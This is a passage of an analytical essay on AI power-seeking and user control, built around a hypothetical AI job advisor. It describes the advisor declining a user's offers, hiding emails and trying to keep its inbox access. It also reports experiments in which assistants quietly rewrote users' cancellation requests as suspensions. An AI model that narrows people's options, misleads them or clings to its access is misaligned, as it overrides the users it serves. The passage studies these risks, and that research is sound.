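Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable. They also note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise says that its prediction holds insofar as trained policies optimise the reward they were trained on.

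*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers what happens when an agent meets a situation unlike its training. It builds on the fact that several goals can fit the same training behaviour. For example, in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

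Krakovna and Kramar call the set of reward functions that fit an agent's training behaviour its *training-compatible goal set*, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random. They then place the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. If carrying on lets it reach n states that it can visit repeatedly, and its discount factor is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on. The proof again swaps rewards. For each goal that favours shutdown, exchanging the shutdown reward with that of one of the n states gives a goal that favours carrying on. With three such states, the fraction is 3/4, as in the fork.

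If the developer trains the job advisor on records of old job searches, the goals "predict which job she will take" and "make sure she takes the job I recommend" are both compatible with its training, because they fit the records equally well. Good behaviour on those records therefore doesn't show which goal the advisor will pursue once it has access to a live inbox.

However, the fraction n/(n + 1) doesn't carry over to the advisor. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training, but the live advisor would meet familiar kinds of jobs and users. A language model is also unlikely to pick up its goals at random, because its earlier training favours some over others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their result is mathematical rather than experimental. The result replaces the idealisation that the agent is optimal with the idealisation that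 it has learned some goal compatible with its training. Whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as a loss is still an open empirical question.

### Securing the match by giving up options

The conflict between POWER and the match rate is sharpest when the advisor commits itself and the user to one course. Suppose it has recommended the hospital job and can decline offers on the user's behalf. While all three offers are open, it can secure any of the jobs by declining the other two, so its POWER over her job is 3/4. If it then declines the start-up and the bank, and neither will renew its offer, the match rate rises to 1 and the advisor's POWER falls to 1/2.

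It might seem that the advisor should wait, since it could always decline the offers later. But its control may not last. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user will revoke its access to her email this month. It would then have only its recommendation, with the match rate of 0.60 and POWER of 0.55 from the table. If it waits a month before declining the offers, its chance of a match is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98.

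The advisor's expected POWER while it waits is about 0.74. Acting now raises the match rate by 2 percentage points but reduces the advisor's POWER by about a third. Acting now is still better under the matching reward, because once the advisor has recommended the hospital, either of the other two jobs would be a mismatch.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows for exceptions. Under most random rewards, the best job would be the start-up or the bank, and committing to the hospital would be a mistake. Once the advisor has recommended the hospital, the matching reward is one of the exceptions.

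The advisor doesn't need to stay switched on. If the user deletes it the next day, she will probably still be at the hospital in six months, when the developer's system checks. Because the advisor is rewarded for only this one recommendation, it has no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources. An auditor who looked only for those familiar signs of power-seeking would miss what it had done.

A longer series of recommendations changes part of this. Suppose access to the user's email lets the advisor secure a match on every later decision too, raising each match rate from 0.60 to 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, losing that access would reduce its future reward by 0.4 × 19 = 7.6. The advisor would still decline the two job offers, which shrinks the user's options, but it would also try to keep its access, and with it its power over her later decisions.

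The incentive to close off the user's options also depends on the developer recording the recommendation before she chooses. If the advisor could revise its recommendation until the day she signed a contract, it could wait for her to decide and then recommend the job she had chosen. It would always get the reward without controlling her, though its advice would be useless.

### Thorstad's objections

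The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the theorems in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the model of Turner and colleagues in more detail. His main target is the argument that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad first objects that an agent won't always do what would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The objection also applies to the job advisor, which can have an incentive without acting on it. But the claim about the advisor is much weaker than the one Thorstad criticises, because the user can lose a good job offer without the advisor wanting to disempower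 anyone.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results support the wrong premise. An agent that was trying to take over the world would have reason to avoid shutdown, but this doesn't show that it would try to take over the world. By their definition, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. This objection would defeat an attempt to derive the job advisor's behaviour from the theorem, but it doesn't affect the match-rate calculation, which starts from the advisor's reward.

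Another objection concerns how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If Turner and colleagues accept this, developers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. But then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown is no longer convincing.

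In the fork, the probability that going left is optimal depends heavily on how many end states we distinguish. If we replace the single end state on the left with ten that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts, and give each an independent random reward, going left becomes optimal with probability 10/13. The match rate doesn't have this problem, because dividing the hospital job into ten states according to which desk the user gets wouldn't change the advisor's chance of a match.

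Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an actual agent behaves by rearranging its values. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. If his values for the two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more rearrangements in which he does something terrible, without making him any more likely to do it. Similarly, if training teaches an agent reasonable values, most of the rearrangements may be irrelevant.

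This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions. It doesn't apply to the argument about the advisor, because the developer deliberately chose a reward that favours control. It does apply to any claim that an advisor trained on an unknown reward would probably try to control its users.

Thorstad also doubts that badly specified rewards will produce catastrophic behaviour in systems that understand morality. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it wouldn't, because its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

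This suggests that a language model can interpret a careless instruction sensibly, at least when it describes what it would do. But the matching reward affects the advisor through training, not as an instruction it can interpret. As with the missing deadline reminders, training can reinforce an occasional lapse even in an advisor that understands why the lapse is wrong.

### Tarsney's partial defence

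Tarsney replies to Thorstad and Gallow that power is a convergent goal in at least a limited sense. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes, rather than the discounted rewards that Turner and colleagues use. He makes three weak assumptions about the agent's utility function: swapping the utilities of outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is, no range of functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others.

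Each path an agent can take gives it access to a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one path offers all of another's lotteries and more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to take the path with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take that path.

These results imply that an agent will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain power. They also apply to gathering information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it, so it keeps every lottery it could already choose and may gain others. By this definition, a job advisor gains power when it asks the user what she wants, because it can then match its recommendation to her preferences more often. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between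 forecasting and steering.

Tarsney also shows that no ranking by power can predict the choices of random agents in every situation. His proof uses two kinds of control. In the example of the three jobs, the first kind lets the advisor rule out any one job, leaving a 50% chance of each of the other two. The second lets it raise the chance of any one job to 60%, leaving a 20% chance of each of the other two.

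| Utilities of the three jobs | Expected utility if it can rule out one job | Expected utility if it can favour one job |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is happy with two of the three jobs would rather rule out the third, while an agent that wants one particular job would rather favour that job. We can't predict which form of control a random agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

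This is a serious limit on predictions about unknown agents, but it doesn't apply to the advisor. Once the advisor has recommended the hospital, its utilities are 1 for the hospital and 0 for the other jobs, so it prefers actions that favour the hospital. Oberman avoids the problem differently. He rejects POWER as the measure of power in his model of advice because it depends on a distribution over reward functions, and instead measures what a person can still guarantee for herself.

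Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with that much power. If future AI agents live in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and takes substantial resources, he expects the idea to predict much less.

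An advisor can have near-absolute power over one user's choice of job and almost none over anything else. If she follows all its recommendations, it can send her to any job, and most rewards that depend on her job would then make her reliance valuable to the advisor. This is the best case for applying Tarsney's results to advisors.

The prediction could still fail if the advisor is averse to controlling people. Tarsney notes that an agent's aversion to seeking power may outweigh what it would gain. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But developers know something about an advisor, because they can train it to leave decisions to the user. They would have to test whether that training holds up against a matching reward.

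## Whether narrowing a user's options counts as gaining control

If an advisor recommends the hospital and then declines the user's other two offers, its advice is certain to come true. Its POWER falls, because it can no longer send her anywhere else. Whether it has gained control over her depends on how control is defined. POWER isn't enough to decide this, because it leaves out what the user herself can do. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have developed several tests that include what she can do.

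### Counting options and measuring empowerment

The simplest test is to count the options she has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ranked sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer, using three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

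They prove that anyone who accepts all three axioms must rank sets solely by how many options they contain, a principle they call naive. By the first axiom, the hospital job alone ties with the bank job alone. Adding the start-up to both preserves the tie, and repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie.

The third axiom is open to doubt because it implies that a choice between two hospital wards offers as much freedom as a choice between a ward and a bank. Suppose the hospital offers the user the same job on ward 3 or ward 4. The ward 3 job alone ties with the bank job alone, so under the axiom the two sets must still tie when we add the ward 4 job to both. Counting options also treats losing the job she wants most the same as losing one she would never take.

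*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions determine what happens. It is the information capacity from her actions to later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is her action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is the number of bits someone would learn about A by seeing S. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. With k possible outcomes, empowerment is at most log₂ k, and it reaches this limit if she can reliably bring about each outcome.

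Suppose an oil company also offers the user a job on a North Sea rig, which she would never take. With four offers open, she can bring about any of four outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the rig job disappears, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If only the hospital job is left, she ends up there whatever she does, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

Empowerment can fall even if every outcome remains possible. If a recruiter assigned the user to one of the four jobs at random, she might still end up in any of them, but her empowerment would be 0. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that it is not enough to measure which states are still accessible to someone, because other people or outside forces may now decide whether she reaches them.

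Yang, Cakmak and colleagues use a variant called *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour rather than the maximum. This variant is easier to estimate, but it falls when the person makes up her mind. In the earlier example with two jobs, true information about the start-up's funding could raise the user's probability of choosing the hospital from 62% to 88%. Her effective empowerment would then fall from 0.96 to 0.53 bits, even though both jobs were still open and she knew more about them.

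Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to a person's ability to achieve goals and doesn't allow for the limits of human reasoning. Their alternative estimates how likely she would be to achieve each goal she might have, given how people actually behave. Both measures equal log₂ k when she can reliably achieve any of k goals, but only theirs falls if she fails to find an option open to her.

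### What the user can guarantee

Oberman objects to empowerment for a related reason, which is that it can't show how much a person has lost by her own standards. He instead asks how well she could do if the advisor sent whatever messages were worst for her. Her *guaranteed value* is

W_u(ε) = max over her policies of [min over the advisor's messages of V_u],

where u describes how much she values each situation and action, and V_u is the expected total of that value, with later rounds discounted. Her reliance ε stays fixed in this calculation. Her policy, which governs what she does when she isn't following the advice, can't depend on what the advice says.

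Oberman defines the user's power as the set of these values, one for each utility u she might have. She has more power in one situation than in another only if she can guarantee at least as much there whatever she wants. Some pairs of situations therefore can't be ranked. For example, a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage over the other. When Oberman needs a single number, he uses the preferences the user had before the advisor influenced her.

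In his smallest example, the user chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. On her own, she always chooses the hard task. If the advisor recommends the easy task and she follows that advice with probability ε, she still does the hard task in a fraction 1 − ε of rounds, so her guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε. At a reliance of ε = 0.8, she can guarantee herself only 0.2, even though both actions remain available.

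Oberman's *monotonicity lemma* generalizes this example. It states that relying more on the advisor never increases what the user can guarantee, whatever she values, and never reduces what the advisor can bring about.

Suppose a user's reliance on the advisor rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The advisor can send its old message 40% of the time and otherwise recommend what she was about to do anyway. The old message still determines 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of her behaviour, and the rest is what she would have done on her own. The advisor can therefore do anything it could do before, so the worst case for her can't have improved.

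This argument depends on what Oberman calls the *echo* condition, which requires that for any action the user might take, the advisor has a message, or a random mixture of messages, that recommends that action and leads to the same results. Without this condition, an advisor can do worse when the user relies on it more. For example, an advisor that can only recommend the easy task, but gets more approval when the user does the hard one, would do better if the user ignored it. Oberman considers the condition realistic because a language model can recommend almost anything.

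The lemma also assumes that the user learns nothing from the advice when she doesn't follow it. A user who does learn from it can guarantee herself at least as much value, but Oberman leaves open whether her guaranteed value always falls as reliance rises.

If the value of each round lies between 0 and 1, he proves that the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reliance ε of 0.05, this limit is 5 out of a possible 10. The loss in the two-action example is far smaller, 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, because one bad choice doesn't affect later rounds. The limit is high because in other situations one bad choice could spoil every later round.

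Oberman's model covers only advice, but the job advisor can also decline offers by email. If the worst case includes the emails it could send, the user can't guarantee herself anything better than her least favourite job, unless she accepts another before the advisor acts. This is true as soon as the advisor has access to her inbox, even if it never declines anything.

Oberman measures the advisor's power separately, by how far it could move events from the user's *default*, which is what would happen without an advisor. Formally,

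Dev(ε) = max over the advisor's policies of TV(what happens with the advisor, the default).

TV stands for *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In a single round, the deviation is at most ε, and it equals ε if the advisor can recommend something the user wouldn't have done. This measure resembles performative power, but it applies to one person and always compares her behavior with how she would act alone.

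Oberman's measure follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 defined one person's power over another as the ability to make them do something they wouldn't otherwise do. It counts the power to help and the power to harm equally. It also doesn't account for how much a change matters, so moving someone to a slightly different desk can count as much as getting them fired.

### Freedom as non-domination

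Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's test, one party can dominate another without influencing them. *Digital Domination* (2025) recounts his three-part definition from 1996, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of such domination.

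In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could close any of them. Someone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it, so the doorkeeper has *standby control* over her choice. Pettit contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's view that a choice is free if all the doors are open.

On Pettit's account, a party can interfere with a person by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading her about it. This counts as interference even if she doesn't want the option. Pettit borrows Berlin's argument that if only the loss of a preferred option counted, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Under that rule, an AI advisor could also remove a user's options without making her less free, as long as it changed her preferences so that she no longer wanted them.

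A person can also interfere with someone's choices without dominating them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. She restricts his choice, but on terms he controls. If she kept the key for longer, whether to annoy him or for his own good, she would dominate him.

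Simpson argues that freedom from domination in this sense is impossible. He imagines three masters, none of whom could overpower a slave alone, though any two could together. If all three are kind, the slave still does what he wants only because they allow it. But some group could band together to attack anyone who lives among other people, and those who could protect her might join it. So if the mere possibility of this is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated.

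This objection makes non-domination hard to use as a yes-or-no test, but we can still ask whether a particular change gives the advisor a new power to interfere that the user can't check. Even if an AI advisor has no will and so can't dominate anyone, its developer can change what it recommends, and so may have standby control over everyone who relies on it.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to seven cases. The fourth column uses the user's own values, and the fifth shows whether the act itself moves events away from her default.

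| Case | Options | Empowerment | Guaranteed value | Moved from default? | Does the advisor dominate her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the rig job, which she would never take | 4 to 3 | 2 to 1.58 bits | Same | No | Yes, if she can't stop it |
| Hides the start-up's offer | Same | Same | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks gambling sites until she cancels | One fewer | Lower for now | Same | Yes, if she would have gambled | No |
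| Blocks them permanently at her request | One fewer | Lower | Same | Yes, if she would have gambled | No, if nobody can lift the block |
| Warns her truthfully about the start-up | Same | Same | Same or higher | Yes | No |
| Gets a bridge on her route closed | 2 to 1 | 1 to 0 bits | Lower, if the bridge was better | Yes | No |
| Increases her reliance | Same | Depends on whose action it is | 1 − ε | Yes, if it recommends something new | Yes, if it can mislead her unchecked |

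Declining the rig job changes nothing the user currently cares about, so the value she is guaranteed, judged by her own standards, stays the same. It falls only for someone who would want to work on a rig. Pettit would still object if the advisor could decline any offer it chose, because the user would then have her other offers only with its permission.

Suppose the advisor archives the email with the start-up's job offer, and the user, who never sees it, assumes the company has turned her down. The offer is still open, and she could accept it if she thought to call. Empowerment and guaranteed value are both calculated as if she will find her best course of action, so neither falls. But the chance that she takes the start-up job falls from 30% to zero. Heitzig and Potham's measure also falls, because it depends on how people actually behave. Pettit counts misleading her about whether an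 option is available as interference.

If the user can cancel the gambling block with a day's notice, she is in the same position as the man with the alcohol cabinet. She has fewer options tonight, but no fewer next week. The block doesn't raise her guaranteed value, because Oberman's definition assumes she could always have resisted gambling by herself. That assumption is false for her, since she needed the block.

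If nobody can lift a permanent block, the advisor has no more say over her gambling than anyone else. Pettit treats obstacles that nobody controls as limits on what a person is able to do, not as domination. But if only the advisor can lift the block, and may do so when it sees fit, the advisor has continuing power over her, even though she might regret either kind of block equally.

Suppose the advisor correctly warns the user that the start-up is about to go bankrupt, and she decides against the job there. The offer stays open, and she rejects it for a reason she can check. But judged only against what she would have done without the warning, this looks like a large exercise of power, since she would have taken the job.

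Suppose a driver has two routes to choose from, and her navigation assistant reports a crack in a bridge on one of them. The city demolishes the bridge, leaving her with one route. Neither she nor the assistant can now influence which route she takes, so the assistant has narrowed her options without gaining any more control over her route.

Oberman separates these effects in his account of disempowerment. He divides a person's loss into *displacement*, which is how much worse her situation has become, and a *channel* term, which is how much less she can guarantee from there because she follows the advice. He then subtracts a credit for whatever a benevolent advisor does better than the worst case. The bridge causes only displacement, while rising reliance in the two-action example causes only a channel loss.

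When a user's reliance on the advisor rises, the effect on her empowerment depends on whether following advice counts as her own action. If it does, she still has two actions with different results, and her empowerment is 1 bit. But suppose we count only what she intended to do, and the advisor always recommends the easy task. When she intends to do the hard task, she does the easy one with probability ε, her level of reliance. The standard formula for the capacity of such a channel then gives an empowerment of 0.62 bits at a reliance of 0.2 and 0.11 bits at 0.8.

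The value a user can guarantee herself also depends on whether she can stop following the advice. If she can stop whenever she likes, that value is still the full 1 per round. Oberman's figure of 1 − ε applies if her deference is a habit she can't simply stop, as with the driver who can no longer find the way alone. Her compliance rate alone doesn't show which is true.

### The argument that narrowing is control

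The argument for treating all narrowing as a gain in control has four premises:

1. The advisor closes an option that the user could have taken.
2. If an option closes, her own choice decides less of what happens to her.
3. Whatever her choice no longer decides, the advisor's choice decides.
4. An advisor whose choice decides more of what happens to her has more control over her.

Therefore, by closing the option, the advisor has gained control over her.

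The rig job challenges the second premise because the user would have taken one of the other jobs anyway, so losing this one hardly seems to reduce her say. The premise still holds because she might change her mind if the other jobs fell through or she needed more money, and the advisor would already have decided for her. But the loss is small if she is very unlikely to want the option.

The gambling block creates a different difficulty because it limits the effect of the user's choice tonight by enforcing one she made earlier, and she may think the earlier choice better reflects what she wants. The premise is then true of her choice tonight but not of her choices over the whole month.

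The third premise is the weakest, because a user can lose control without the advisor gaining any. Once the bridge is gone, neither the driver nor the assistant decides which route she takes. If two employers run out of money and withdraw their offers, the user loses two options, but the advisor gains only an easier prediction.

The word "decides" in the fourth premise needs a careful definition. The advisor's true warning changes which job the user takes, but she could have heard it and still joined the start-up. If every influence on a decision counted as control, giving users more useful information would give an advisor more control over them.

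The conclusion also rests on a confusion between gaining control and using it. The advisor has been able to decline the user's job offers since she gave it access to her inbox. When it declines two of them, it uses that power to settle which job she takes, and afterwards it has less power over that choice than before. Declining the offers can leave her worse off without giving the advisor any new control.

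### Whose choice the outcome follows

A better proposal is that narrowing counts as gaining control when the outcome comes to depend more on the advisor's choice and less on the user's. We can test this by changing one choice at a time. First we ask how often the user would end up in a different job if the advisor had recommended a different one but her preference had stayed the same. Then we ask how often she would end up in a different job if her preference had been different but the recommendation had stayed the same.

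The table uses the match-rate model from the job-offer example, in which a user who follows the advice always ends up in the recommended job. In the third row, the advisor declines all offers other than the one it recommends.

| What happens | Her job changes if the advisor names another | Her job changes if she prefers another |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor recommends a job | 20% | 80% |
| The advisor raises her reliance to 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
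| The advisor declines both rival offers | 100% | 0% |
| Two employers withdraw their offers | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the first two rows, ε and 1 − ε, match Oberman's two measures in the two-action example, where the advisor can move the user from her default with probability ε and she can guarantee herself 1 − ε. In both of the last two rows, the user is left with one job and no empowerment, but the advisor's choice determines which job it is only in the third row.

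Simpson discusses a similar philosophical test by Niko Kolodny for whether one person would succeed in interfering with another if he decided to, with everyone else's will held fixed as far as possible. Kolodny's test covers what someone could do, while the table shows what difference the advisor's choice makes when it follows a given policy. An advisor that could decline offers but never did would therefore look harmless in the table, even though it had standby control.

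The proposal needs two refinements. First, the test has to start before the advisor chooses which job to recommend, and cover everything it does afterwards. If an auditor started testing only after the advisor had declined the offers, a new recommendation would change nothing, so the auditor would find no control.

If the advisor falsely says that the start-up is bankrupt, the user herself decides against working there, and she could still have chosen otherwise. To distinguish this lie from a true warning, we have to ask whether the advice brings her closer to the job she would choose if she knew the relevant facts. A true warning does, while the lie moves her further away. However, somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

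With these refinements, a user's options can narrow without the advisor gaining control. When employers withdrew their job offers, for example, the advisor gained no more say over which job the user took. An advisor can also gain control while every option stays open, because the user's growing reliance on it can shift the decision to the advisor.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant redirected a decision without closing any options. In the experiment, 360 American adults managed an imaginary investment, decided to withdraw it, and asked the assistant to write the cancellation letter. For one group of 60, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it did not point out the change. Participants could send the letter, hold it or ask for revisions, and anyone who said it should announce a withdrawal got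 a correct version.

Even so, 45 of the 60 sent the assistant's version. 11.7% sent a letter that carried out their instruction, compared with 88.3% in a group whose assistant did as they asked. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked whether the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their minds.

This is good evidence that open options don't protect a user who doesn't notice what is happening, but it probably overstates how many people acted against their wishes. Of the 45, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Among people whose assistant had obeyed them, 43% also ended up preferring a suspension. The assistant's replies were scripted, so the experiment doesn't show how often real assistants do this. But in a separate test by Yang, six language models helped a simulated founder who decided not to take a company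 public. When asked for an email telling the board, the models announced only a delay or a pause in 36 of 90 cases.

If an advisor is rewarded when the user takes the job it recommended, narrowing her options in a way that increases its reward usually counts as gaining control. Closing an option raises the match rate only when the user would otherwise have ended up in a different job from the recommended one. Declining the rig job has no effect on the rate because she would never have taken it, but some users would have joined the start-up, so declining its offer raises the rate. The exceptions are restrictions the user controls, such as a block she asked for and can cancel.

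### Intent, consent, reversibility and benefit

Defenders of an advisor that narrows a user's options might say that it meant no harm, that the user agreed, that she can undo the change, or that she is better off. Some of these replies bear on whether the advisor has control over her, and others only on whether it has wronged her.

Whether an advisor gains control over a user doesn't depend on its intent. In experiments by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, an assistant in a simulated grid of obstacles learned to increase one person's empowerment. A bystander, whose interests were not part of the assistant's goal, lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. The assistant could take away the bystander's influence without aiming to. An advisor that forgets to mention the start-up's deadline has the same effect on the user's job as one that stays silent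 on purpose. Intent does matter for blame, and for predicting what the advisor will do if someone blocks its first method.

Consent affects control if the user can withdraw it. With the gambling block, the advisor acts on the user's terms and remains bound by them after she changes her mind. Accepting a developer's terms of service once doesn't have this effect, although it may make the advisor's later actions less wrong. Pettit also distinguishes welcoming a restriction from controlling it. A user who is glad that the advisor declined the rig job has still lost that option, and may have had no way to keep it.

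It can be hard to tell whether a user's earlier instruction still applies. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, so he told an assistant not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. The refusal enforced his own rule, but if he had wanted to drop the rule and the assistant had still refused, it would have taken over the decision.

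Whether a reversible change gives the advisor control over the user depends on who can reverse it. If the user can, she keeps control. If only the advisor can, she depends on its goodwill, which gives it more lasting power over her than a permanent change would. A permanent change, such as a lapsed job offer, may be the worst outcome for her, but it leaves the advisor nothing more to decide about that job. Reversibility is therefore a poor defence of a change that only the advisor can undo.

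The user's benefit affects only whether the control is wrong and how wrong it is. In Oberman's two-action example, suppose the advisor always recommends the hard task that the user values. She does it every round and gets the full value of 1, but at a reliance of 0.8 her guaranteed value is still 0.2. She may never regret relying on the advisor, but if a software update made it recommend the easy task, she would do the easy task in four rounds out of five.

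## What trained systems have done when predictability or approval was rewarded

The experiments closest to the job advisor rewarded something slightly different from a match, such as a predictable world, a click or a user's approval. They still show which incentives trained systems can learn to act on in practice. The older experiments used small simulated worlds, while later work trains language models or examines real conversations.

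### Hiding, watching and stopping

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) put an agent in a grid with two rooms. One room is empty, and in the other, particles move around and bounce off the walls. The agent sees only the cells near it, and it can "tag" a particle in view to stop it permanently. The larger version has five particles and 225 cells, of which the agent sees 25 at a time.

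None of the rewards included a term for tagging. The researchers gave different agents different rewards for predictability or knowledge, and the agents learned very different ways of dealing with the particles.

| What the reward favoured | What the agent did | Similar behaviour in an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what it had usually seen | Often hid in the empty room | Avoids users who are hard to predict |
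| Learning where the particles were | Found the particles and watched them | Asks the user questions |
| Beliefs about the particles that stayed the same | Found the particles and stopped them | Closes off the user's other options |

Watching and stopping both tell the agent where a particle is, but only stopping keeps its beliefs the same. Let q be the agent's current belief about a particle's position, and let q̄ be the average of its beliefs in the episode so far. One part of the reward in the last row measures how familiar the current belief is:

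familiarity = E_q[log q̄].

Suppose a particle has spent equal time in each of four cells while the agent watched it. The agent always knows where the particle is, but q̄ gives each cell a probability of 1/4, so familiarity is log(1/4), or about −1.39. If the agent had stopped the particle at the start, q̄ would put all the probability on one cell, and familiarity would be 0, the highest possible value. The full reward adds a bonus that encourages the agent to explore.

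A matching reward doesn't penalise change in this way. The user can change her mind every week as long as she ends up in the recommended job. But the advisor has to name that job in advance, so watching her helps only if it reveals what she will eventually choose, while taking away her other options works however often she changes her mind.

Agents with similar rewards also gained control in two other simulated environments. They shot approaching monsters in the video game Doom, and they immobilised a bouncing box in a large room. Adding a bonus for gaining information changed the kind of control one agent learned. It trapped the box against a wall and let it bounce back and forth in the gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent left the box some movement because this gave it more information.

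Another agent's reward was an estimate of its own empowerment. It didn't learn to control the objects, though in two of the environments it looked at them somewhat more often than a random agent did. This fits the earlier finding that POWER and the match rate can move in opposite directions, although the agent's limited view may also explain the result.

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", introduced the reward that later led an agent to hide. At each step, the agent's reward is log p(s), where s is its current situation and p is a model fitted to the situations the agent has already met in that episode. With no other reward, agents in the 2019 work learned more impressive behaviour than hiding. They learned to play Tetris, fight enemies in Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling over.

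Berseth and colleagues chose environments where disruptive events occur whatever the agent does. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, so the agent has to keep clearing them for the board to stay familiar. An agent that sees only part of its world can instead avoid disruption by going where little happens.

In another of their environments, enemies chase the agent through a maze. It can escape to a safe room, but the doors are in different places each time, so getting there brings more surprises than staying put. Agents learned to make the trip, accepting a lower reward at first for a higher one later, as the advisor that cultivates reliance does.

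Clearing Tetris blocks harms nobody, but Rhinehart and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for predictability might trap or destroy living things that make its surroundings unpredictable, unless it expected to reduce its uncertainty more by cooperating with them. Their experiments show that such a reward can lead an agent to control its surroundings. But the experiments included no people, who could object, leave or learn to distrust the agent, so they don't show how easily an advisor would learn to control a person.

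### Predictors that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can learn to influence the outcomes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a program that repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both numbers vary around 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round.

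Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1, and we add up the squared errors. A program that always guesses 0 for both has an average error of 2 per round. If it always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises from 1 to about 1.25, but this guess makes the first number easier to predict, and the error there falls from 1 to 0. The total error is then about 1.25.

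Programs didn't learn to guess high under ordinary training, because the benefit of a high guess arrives a round later. Krueger and colleagues then used *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to guess high then has an easier first number to predict, so it scores well and the method copies it. In large populations, programs often learned to guess high, even though the error measure hadn't changed.

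Replacing copies more often made the problem worse. It appeared even when the method compared copies after every step, before the latest guess could bring any benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that guesses high now probably also guessed high a step ago, so it already benefits from that earlier guess.

A developer could do something similar without this exact method. Suppose she releases several versions of the job advisor, keeps the one with the highest match rate, makes new versions of it and repeats the process. Even if each version trains only on old records, where it can't affect anyone's options, she chooses between versions based on what happened to real users, so her choice can favour a version that steers them.

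A second experiment tested whether a discount factor of 0 makes a system ignore later rounds. The agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round but raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round on average, while one that always defects gets −0.5. If only the current reward counts, the agent should defect every time.

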